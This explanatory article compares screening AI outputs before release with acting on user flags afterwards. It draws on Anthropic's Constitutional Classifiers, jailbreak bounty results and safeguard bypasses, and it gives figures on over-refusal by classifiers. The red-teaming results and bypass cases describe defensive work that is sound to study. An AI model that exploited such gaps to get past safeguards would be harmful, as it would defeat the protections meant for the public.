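# Screening AI outputs before release or relying on flags afterwards

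## What it means to check AI outputs before or after release

A small part of what chatbots, image generators and other AI systems produce is harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon, a sexual image of a real person or wrong advice about a medicine. The company or person running the system (the operator) has to decide when to look for such outputs. Pre-screening means checking an output, whole or in pieces, before its audience can see it, and withholding it if it fails. Post-hoc flagging means releasing outputs unchecked and reviewing those that users report as harmful, wrong or against the rules. Each report is called a flag. A third approach pre-screens some outputs and relies on flags for others, depending on how much harm they could do.

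Governments faced a similar choice over the printing press. England's Licensing Act of 1662 required printers to obtain approval before publishing, a system lawyers call prior restraint. Parliament let the Act lapse permanently in 1695, and authors could then print without approval and answer for libel or sedition in court afterwards. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that liberty of the press means freedom from restraint before publication, and that punishing criminal matter afterwards does not violate it. The parallel with AI is loose, because the licenser was a state official reading a citizen's manuscript, whereas an AI operator withholds its own software's output from a customer who asked for it.

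The legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, applied the distinction to online communities. Moderators act *ex ante* when they use their control of the software to allow some actions and prohibit others, and *ex post* when they punish offenders and repair damage. Acting beforehand can produce consistency, since the same rules apply to all content, but readers have to wait for the check. Acting afterwards saves moderators' attention for the places that need it, though unwanted material can do damage if it stays up too long. Grimmelmann treats timing as independent of whether people or software do the checking, but in practice there is often too much material for people to check beforehand. By his figure for YouTube, screening every upload by hand would have taken three daily shifts of six thousand employees each. AI operators who pre-screen therefore rely mainly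 on output classifiers, models that estimate the probability that an output is harmful. The operator sets a threshold and withholds any output that scores above it.

### From prompt to correction

Suppose a user with no evidence asks a chatbot to write a post accusing a named neighbour of stealing parcels. The operator can first intervene after the system receives the prompt but before it generates any output. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers on each request to its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, and refuses those that break its policies before they reach the image model.

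If the request passes, the model generates an answer, and the operator can check that answer before displaying it. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a monitoring model examines the final picture, and OpenAI blocks the picture if it violates policy. The operator can also check an output when the user tries to share it. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company reserves the right to stop users from sharing a chat that contains a problematic prompt or answer.

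Once the accusation has been shared, the neighbour or anyone else who sees the chat can flag it. At OpenAI, automated systems and trained staff review these reports. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists possible penalties, including a warning, a block on sharing and loss of the account, and allows for reversal on appeal if the company made a mistake. The operator can correct only what it controls, so if the user has pasted the accusation into a neighbourhood forum, that copy stays up until the forum's moderators remove it.

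Pre-screening takes place after an output is generated and before it is displayed, while post-hoc flagging begins once somebody has seen it. Checking the prompt comes earlier than either, but it is a poor substitute for checking the output. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, assembled about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers to train a harm detector. Of the 18,768 answers to harmful prompts in their collection, 6,091 were benign, so blocking on the prompt alone would have stopped thousands of acceptable answers. Conversely, 160 harmful answers came from prompts with no harmful intent. These proportions do not carry over to live traffic, since the researchers deliberately used an uncensored model to produce many of the harmful answers, but both kinds of mismatch occur.

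### Arrangements between the two methods

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece while the model is still writing it. An operator can check a streamed answer one piece at a time. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud service, describes a default mode in which the service holds text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and releases each piece only if it passes. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes the same default. This is still pre-screening because the user sees no unchecked text, but if the fourth piece fails, the first three are already on the screen.

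Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, in which text goes to the user at once while the filter runs alongside. AWS blocks later chunks once the scan finds something inappropriate. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (a fair-sized paragraph) of the offending passage. It first limited the mode to approved customers, but according to its *Content streaming*, the mode is now open to all customers, and developers should remove text already on display when a late signal arrives. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous one for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

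Li and colleagues built a finer-grained monitor that scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. It ends the answer once the number of harmful tokens reaches a limit, *k*, that the operator chooses. A lower *k* stops harmful answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones. On average the monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens, but a user reading the answer as it appeared would already have seen that part.

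An operator can also check the whole answer after showing it, and then remove it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has done this with answers on politically sensitive subjects. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked DeepSeek's R1 model about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began writing about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the answer and suggested another topic. In a test by the German broadcaster DW, a 677-word answer about the detention of Uyghurs vanished after two seconds. The purpose here was censorship, but a safety check run at the same point would work the same way, and users could still keep an answer by taking a screenshot before it was deleted.

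Operators also review outputs well after release without waiting for a user to report them, which is neither pre-screening nor post-hoc flagging as defined above. Anthropic runs real-time classifiers to guard against help with biological weapons, and a second set of monitors offline. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the offline monitors perform better because they do not have to keep up with a live conversation, but they come too late for the company to intervene right away. They are used to measure how often the real-time classifiers miss harmful content or flag harmless content. Later review can also cover more than one message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations is more worrying. OpenAI's automated systems pick out accounts and conversations, and trained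 staff then read the surrounding context before deciding whether to ban the user or, where the risk to others is imminent and credible, notify the police.

Fast removal further blurs the boundary between checking before and after release. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, describe removing an item promptly after a flag as "formally ex post, but approximating ex ante". A system that nominally pre-screens can also release unchecked text. If Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the developer learns of this only from an error message in the response.

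### Proactive detection on social media

Much of the evidence about checking content comes from social media companies, whose reports use the term "proactive detection", which readers can easily mistake for pre-screening. It means finding rule-breaking content by automated search before anyone reports it. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the rate as the share of all the content the company acted on that it found and acted on before users reported it. A post can therefore count as proactively detected after thousands of people have viewed it, as long as none of them had reported it. Meta acknowledges that the rate does not reflect how long detection took or how many times people viewed the content first. The rate also excludes violations that the company never found.

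TikTok's figures for Nepal show that proactive removals, those made before a user reports the video, can still come more than a day after posting. According to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*, the company removed 1,961,698 videos there in the first quarter of 2026, 99.2% of them proactively and 86.5% within 24 hours. Even if every video that users reported first was among the slow removals, at least 12.7% of the total, or about 249,000 videos, were removed proactively but took more than a day. The gap is smaller worldwide, where IT-Online, a South African news site, gives a proactive rate of 99.3%, with 94.4% of removals within 24 hours of posting. Neither set of figures includes how many videos TikTok stopped before anyone could watch them. Prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content, is a better guide to exposure. The same caution applies when an AI company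 reports a high rate of automated detection without saying when detection happens.

### Base rate, false positives and misses

Every check makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable output that the check treats as harmful, and a miss is a harmful output that the check lets through. The number of each depends on the quality of the classifier and on the base rate, the share of outputs that are harmful before any check. The table gives an invented case in which an operator uses a classifier to check 100,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.5%, and withholds 90% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the acceptable ones.

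| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 (misses) | 500 |
| Acceptable | 995 (false positives) | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

The check stops 90% of the harmful outputs. Yet more than two thirds of what the operator withholds is acceptable, because acceptable outputs outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1 and even a 1% error rate on them produces many false positives. This share falls sharply when harmful outputs are more common. About 44% of the answers in Li and colleagues' collection are harmful. On 100,000 outputs in that proportion, the same classifier would make 39,600 correct detections and 560 false positives, so fewer than 2% of the withheld outputs would be mistakes. A classifier can therefore score well on a test set full of harmful examples and still mostly interrupt innocent users once it is in service.

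True base rates are hard to find. The table's figure comes from IT-Online, which reports that TikTok removed about 0.5% of everything uploaded worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025. That removal rate leaves out harmful videos that TikTok never found and includes acceptable ones it removed in error. TikTok later reinstated 8.4 million of the 175.3 million videos it took down. Newsrooms use rules of thumb to deal with the same uncertainty. The International Press Institute's guidance on reader comments advises that checking after posting may be enough where problematic posts are unlikely. It suggests considering a check before posting for controversial topics or for journalists who are regular targets of abuse.

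### Who sees an output, and what it does

Findings about flags on social media carry over well to AI outputs in public places but much less well to private chats, where the person who asked may be the only reader. Many people can see a social media post or a comment on a news site, and any of them, including a victim, can report it. If the false accusation against the neighbour never leaves the chat, the neighbour cannot know it exists, and the user, who got what they wanted, has no reason to complain. Someone who asked in good faith and received bad medical advice would want to report it but may not realise it is bad. OpenAI invites people to report other people's chats, but this covers only chats that somebody has shared, because outsiders cannot see the rest.

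Whether a check comes before release depends on the audience, since one output can be shown first to the person who made it and later to the public. For example, OpenAI uses automated tools and human review to determine what appears in its public Explore feed. Such a check can happen before strangers see an item but after its creator has seen it.

An AI system's output may be an action, such as a click or a command, that nobody reads. Anthropic gave its models the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the launch as a shift from chatbots to AI that can perform real-world tasks. If the user's assistant fills in and submits the landlord's online complaint form, the accusation against the neighbour takes effect on release, possibly before the user has read it. The assistant's operator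 cannot withdraw it as DeepSeek withdraws an answer, and undoing the damage depends on the landlord. Pre-screening an action therefore has to mean holding it until the check is complete, because a flag raised afterwards can only prompt someone to repair the damage.

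## The case for screening outputs before release

Supporters of pre-screening point first to harms that cannot be undone. An operator can delete a false accusation and publish a correction, but it cannot make a reader forget a working method for growing a dangerous virus. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and blocked almost all biology questions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company said it had expected to frustrate legitimate users, but that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Mistaken blocks could be remedied in ways that a biological attack could not, because a weaker model still answered the blocked questions and Anthropic could improve its rules later.

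Flags are also unlikely to reveal that a model has helped someone with a weapon, since the only reader in a private chat is the person who wanted the help. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had caught unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

That leaves the provider, the company whose computers run the model. Every output passes through its systems before reaching anyone, so it is the only party certain to have the chance to check, though it does not always do so. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms its contractors used between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so reviewers never received the suspicious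 exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model. After excluding its own teams' work and deliberate testing, it had 62 high-risk conversations, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse. The argument for screening by the provider fails when a model's weights (the numbers that define it) have been published or stolen, because anyone who has them can run the model without a screen.

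A screen can protect people even if it sometimes fails. Anthropic expected in 2025 that the attackers it was most worried about would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how this helps the defender. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply if one trick works on every question, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject.

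A long project also gives the company time to notice the attacker by reviewing conversations afterwards, so the argument is stronger against relying on users' flags than against later checks in general.

### How Anthropic built its first screen

Sharma and colleagues started with a set of written rules, which they call a constitution. It lists both permitted and restricted subjects. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow the model to explain high-school chemistry and list common medications, but not to help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Spelling out what is allowed helps stop the classifier from treating all chemistry as dangerous.

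The researchers then had a language model without safety training write questions in every category and both harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples to produce more, had a model generate attacks of known types, and added ordinary harmless conversations. Because the harmful examples are synthetic, an operator does not have to wait for real attempts, which are rare.

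The researchers used this material to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. At each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Like Li and colleagues' monitor, it can work on a partial answer, so the system doesn't have to hold back the whole answer first.

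The answer check stopped most of the attacks that got past the prompt check. On a sample of attacks collected during testing, about 14% succeeded against a model protected only by its safety training. Checking prompts cut this to 2%, and checking answers as well cut it to 0.5%.

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses, and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. No attack on the classifiers produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from an engineering error that let the system send up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer, so screening also depends on the surrounding software stopping the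 output in time.

The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. They tested it on questions about chemical weapons, using attacks they had kept out of the training data. The model blocked 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

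These results came from rules that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The number of users a screen inconveniences therefore depends heavily on how broad its rules are.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the screen in stages and tested each one. The original answer classifier scored answers without the question, though "use the second one and double the amount" could be advice about a cake or about a poison. They first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then scores the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This screen was harder to get past but cost about 50% more to run than the older design.

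Screening takes less compute when two classifiers work in a cascade. The first uses little compute and scores every exchange, then passes the suspicious ones to a second classifier that is more accurate but uses more compute. Only the second classifier can trigger a refusal. A false positive at the first stage takes a little computing time and the user never notices it, so the operator can set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges.

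The first classifier needed about a third as much compute as the second, and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on 100 exchanges takes 100 units of compute, the cascade takes about 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second. The cascade, newer underlying models and other savings together cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier had needed. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process everything.

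The researchers therefore looked for a first stage that needed almost no extra computation, and chose a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Training sets the weights so that harmful exchanges get high probabilities and harmless ones get low probabilities. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

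A probe's total can jump on a single token for no good reason, and one jump would be enough to flag a harmless answer. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens before converting them into probabilities, so that only a sustained run of high values counts as a sign of harm. The deployed system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which is simpler because it stores only one number.

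Each training label applied to a whole exchange, but many harmful answers begin with harmless text. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score ordinary opening sentences as harmful. The researchers therefore made errors count most at the tokens where the probe's score was highest. Harmless openings then had little influence on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carried a heavy penalty. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

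On recorded attacks, the probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them was more accurate than using either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and refuses if the result is too high. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic in a month-long trial.

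### How well the newer versions performed

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack the screens, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues reported, including those for their rebuilt copy of the older design.

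| Version | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
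| Final system: probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme defeated the intermediate cascade version, but it took substantial effort.

The counts are too small to rank the newer versions against each other. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for judging the answer together with its prompt. The three versions that do so had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with the 18 to 19 expected at the older rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the versions protected different models, and Anthropic changed half the questions and the payment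 scheme partway through.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations in 2024 or early 2025, under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, under broader rules. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with the older design and find a fall of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly less than the final system. The refusal rate is also not the same as the false-positive rate, because some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get harmful answers.

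The saving in computing is much larger and does not depend on a handful of events. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed on the traffic of one of its large models, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. With so little extra computing, an operator has little financial reason to screen only a sample of its outputs.

### What AI companies block in real time

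By mid-2026 Anthropic was blocking a much wider range of subjects. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists those that classifiers flag on Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A flagged request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model. Up to 5% of sessions may therefore have involved one, far more than the Sonnet trial's figure of 0.05% of queries would suggest, even allowing for sessions with many queries.

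Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. On Fable 5, it aims to block all requests for prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a system with its owner's permission, because it cannot yet reliably tell who is asking. It allows many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It aims to allow routine defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, although the safety margin also blocks some of it.

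Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, describes a screen with the same two stages. A probe escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to a classifier, and the outputs of both determine whether the traffic is blocked. Anthropic also changed what it blocks. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to search because they lack the source code.

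OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier picks out biology content, and a check that takes more compute runs only on that content. Sorting by subject is simpler than looking for signs of an attack, but it also sends harmless content, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage.

Some checks only monitor. When Anthropic introduced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, it monitored a percentage of traffic and decided on review that some of the flagged conversations were benign. If the classifier had blocked them, those users would have lost their answers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's cybersecurity categories likewise lead to one of three responses: allow, monitor or block. Anthropic can also take milder measures than blocking, such as adding instructions to the model's prompt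 to steer the answer when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware.

An operator can also screen some customers less strictly than others. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, updated in October 2026, security professionals who prove their identity can do work that the company blocks for everyone else. The program has three levels of access, and the highest, for testing systems such as power grids, involves a review with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic generally requires these customers to let it retain their data to look for misuse, so it relies more on later checks when it blocks less in advance.

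Users can contest a mistaken block only if they know about it. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI without showing users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, the company made these safeguards visible and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

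### Harms the rules did not foresee

A screen can recognise a forbidden subject in an unfamiliar form, so the critics' objection that it stops only what its designers thought of is weaker for new ways of asking than for new kinds of harm. The improved classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 blocked 95% of attacks that were not in their training data, some of them entirely novel. But a screen trained on chemical weapons will let through a false accusation against a neighbour, however well it works, because no rule covers it.

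Supporters reply that an operator can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier quickly. Anthropic did this to make a screen more precise after launching Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In August 2026 it reported that, in its tests, biology questions were switched to a weaker model about 85% less often. Users could get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results and symptoms, but not with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

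Anthropic has also tightened a screen at short notice. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards soon after its launch. The US government imposed export controls after learning of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not verify their nationality. By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

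The repair took eighteen days, which is quick for this kind of work, but the model was offline the whole time. If it had stayed in service, users could have kept exploiting the gap until the new classifier was ready. The damage would probably have been slight in this case, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. But if the screen had let through instructions for a biological weapon, the argument from irreversible harm would count against screening too, because a new rule cannot take back what users have already read.

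Operators can reduce this risk by blocking more than they think necessary, as Anthropic did with biology, so that they depend less on foreseeing each danger. They still need people to report failures. The June repair began with a report after release, much as a correction under post-hoc flagging does, though the report came from outside researchers who were looking for faults. Anthropic accepts that making any model completely jailbreak-proof is probably impossible. It has opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

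## The case for releasing outputs and acting on flags

Supporters of flagging outputs after release want reports like the one from Amazon's researchers to be the normal way to find bad outputs. They argue that an operator cannot list every harm in advance, but it can release its outputs, hear from the people who use them and correct what goes wrong.

One argument for releasing outputs first is that a wrongly blocked output is hard to contest. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a nurse poisons a patient, and a classifier blocks it. The novelist can complain about the refusal but cannot show that the blocked scene was harmless, because nobody outside the operator has seen it. If the operator releases the scene and a reader objects, both can point to the same text.

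A novelist knows what a scene is for. A classifier can read a purpose stated in the prompt but cannot check it, which is why Anthropic blocks some legitimate security work. People who see an output in context can often tell a joke from a threat when software cannot.

Flags may also reveal harms that nobody thought to screen for. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), an article on AI liability, argues that even sophisticated advance checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real-world use. Reviewers can also spend more time on each case because they look only at what somebody objects to. Meta moved toward this approach in January 2025, when it began waiting for a user's report before acting on less severe violations.

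*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the opposing case that rules made in advance can prevent harm instead of compensating for it, and that some AI harms are latent. For example, a chatbot might advise a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man. This harms her, but one answer gives her no reason to suspect it.

The argument about contesting decisions also depends less on timing than it first appears, because an operator can hide a removal as easily as a block. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, observed that when YouTube removed a video after a flag, it gave no specific explanation and often left no sign that the video had existed. An operator that screens outputs before release, announces its blocks and hears appeals may leave users better informed than one that deletes outputs silently, although users still cannot see the blocked answer.

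### Preventing speech or censuring it afterwards

Chiao and Harel use a thought experiment to examine the choice. One person is about to assault another, and you can press a button that painlessly makes the attacker lose interest. Pressing it seems obviously right, since it spares the victim injury and the attacker prison. Now suppose the button stops every assault. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, so the button would also stop comforting hugs and pats on the back. Software that blocks whole categories of speech is like this second button.

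They identify four considerations. The first is fit, or how closely a rule covers the acts it is meant to cover. When a rule is vague or too broad, judging each case afterwards lets people excuse harmless acts such as hugs. Error costs also favour acting afterwards if silencing innocent speech does more damage than letting harmful speech through. Transparency favours it too, because a dispute over a particular statement attracts more public attention than a company's internal rules. The last consideration is norm adaptation, a society's ability to revise its standards. People who break a norm make others decide whether they still believe in it, which is hard to do with a post that never appears.

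Chiao and Harel conclude that prevention suits narrowly defined, high-stakes speech governed by stable norms, with child sexual abuse images as their clearest example. They are more inclined to wait where the line is uncertain, as between bad taste and harassment. But they concede that high volume favours prevention. Writing a precise rule takes a lot of work, which is easier to justify when the rule will apply to millions of posts that nobody could judge one by one.

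Some of these reasons are weaker when the speaker is a machine. Chiao and Harel value civil disobedience and the public lesson people draw from seeing a wrongdoer punished, but a chatbot does not disobey laws in protest or learn from being shamed. Censure after the event can influence only the user who asked for the output or the company that supplied it.

Fit matters as much for AI outputs as for human speech, since the same sentence can be a threat or a line of dialogue whether a person or an AI wrote it. The harm from errors still matters, but a wrongful block now harms the reader instead of the speaker. The loss is often small, because the user can rephrase the question or try another system. It could be grave for someone who needs to know whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine. Chiao and Harel also suggest judging any misinformation filter by imagining it in the hands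 of people with very different views. DeepSeek's deleted answers about Tiananmen Square are an example of how a chatbot could be filtered in such hands.

The argument that releasing outputs lets norms adapt may be stronger for AI than for human speech. People have had only a few years to decide how a chatbot should discuss politics or talk to a grieving teenager, so today's rules are unlikely to be the right ones. But a private chat doesn't change public norms unless somebody publishes it, so the argument applies mostly to outputs that other people can see.

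Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, add a reason to treat instructions differently from opinions. They ask what a moderator can achieve no matter how readers respond. A warning label will not stop a reader who wants to build a bomb. The only reliable way to stop him is to keep the information from reaching him in any form, including a cipher. If the same information also helps people make fertiliser, they lose it too.

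Pre-screening does more to prevent harm from instructions than from unfounded opinions. If a claim about vaccine safety contains no real information, for example, blocking it removes none, and a reader who distrusts the moderator can still act as if the claim were true.

### Regulation and liability

Economists have studied the same choice for other dangers. Donald Wittman described it in 1977 as a choice between monitoring inputs, such as a driver's speed, and monitoring outputs, such as crashes. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors for choosing between safety rules set in advance and liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than the authorities do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. Rules work better when those people could not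 pay for all the harm they might cause, or would probably never face a lawsuit, because the threat of paying then does little to make them careful. The fourth factor is the administrative cost of each system.

Shavell (2011) gives an example of enforcement costs in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts a restaurant's long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent an expected $3,000 of harm and are worth installing. If an inspector checks every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant.

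Under a negligence rule, a court investigates only after a fire, and an owner who did not install sprinklers pays for the harm. Owners without sprinklers would pay an average of $4,000, so they buy the system. Only 1% of restaurants then have a fire, and if each investigation also costs $500, enforcement averages $5 per restaurant. Random inspections cost less than inspecting every restaurant, but still more than investigating after fires. With a fine of $100,000, inspectors would have to visit at least 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant.

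Because courts examine so few cases, they can examine each one thoroughly. In Shavell's example, inspecting every restaurant stops being worthwhile once a visit costs more than $1,000, whereas an investigation after a fire could cost up to $100,000 and still be worthwhile. Similarly, a person who reviews only flagged AI answers has time to study the whole conversation, which would be impossible if people had to approve every answer. This advantage is much smaller for automated checks, which can now run with little extra computing.

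The comparison also holds only if a flag can lead to a loss for the operator, such as a lawsuit, a fine or fewer customers. The restaurant owner installs sprinklers for fear of a $100,000 bill, but an operator that merely deletes a flagged answer pays nothing for having released it, so the flag gives it no reason to take more care.

Shavell's conditions help show which AI harms liability could address. The neighbour falsely accused of stealing parcels could sue if he learned of the accusation, and a large company could afford the damages, so liability has a reasonable chance of working. A company that helped someone start a pandemic could never pay for the harm, and the person it helped would not complain. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that either liability or regulation can be better depending on the circumstances, and that using both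 is generally better than relying on one.

Courts also make mistakes, which Shavell's sprinkler example leaves out. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from doing useful things. A safety standard set in advance can encourage such activity if complying with it reduces firms' penalties or sometimes removes their liability. An AI company that cannot predict which answers will lead to a lawsuit may refuse far more questions than a clear rule would require, so relying on liability does not guarantee that users will get more answers.

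### How a flag becomes a correction

Users usually flag content through a form. Crawford and Gillespie compared the forms on several sites in the early 2010s. Vine, a short-video service, offered a single button and no way to give a reason. YouTube had menus and sub-menus, a field for when the problem appeared in the video, and up to 500 characters for an explanation. The Guardian required users to write something when they reported a reader's comment.

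The site then triages the reports, sorting them by priority. YouTube looked immediately at videos flagged as sexual content involving minors, and might put graphic nudity ahead of drug abuse. Who sends the flag can also matter. In 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers", people and organisations that could report up to 20 videos at a time.

On most sites an employee or contractor makes the first decision and passes doubtful cases to the team that writes the rules. That team can keep an item that breaks a rule. YouTube kept the video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during protests in 2009, because its news value outweighed its violence. Context can also lead a site to reverse a removal. YouTube took down a video that showed a teenage girl giving birth in a schoolyard, then restored it after learning that a British health service had made it to discourage teenage pregnancy, which a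 classifier could not have determined from the footage alone.

The person who flagged the item and the person who made it both need to hear the result before either can appeal. In 2014 Facebook had a page where people could follow their reports and cancel them before review. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something on social media. Many wanted a similar service, with updates at each stage, as with a parcel. Several had waited weeks without seeing any action. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* calls for clearer and more regular communication with people who report abuse.

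Deleting a chatbot's answer does less than removing a social media post, because the model can still give much the same answer to the next person who asks. The operator also has to change the model, its instructions or the filter around it, or the review team will keep seeing the same fault.

### What a flag leaves unsaid

Crawford and Gillespie call flags "remarkable more for what they cannot express than what they can". A flag records an objection but seldom how strongly the person feels or whether they think the rule itself is wrong. No site in their comparison let users mark something as troubling but worth keeping up. The menus also limit what people can report. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, asked users whether a picture had the right rating, so they had no way to say it should not be on the site at all.

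A low number of flags is even harder to interpret, and an operator that treats it as approval is guessing. Only a tiny fraction of viewers flag anything. The others may approve, be indifferent, not know about the flag button or doubt that using it will help. Some may be offended but believe the item should remain.

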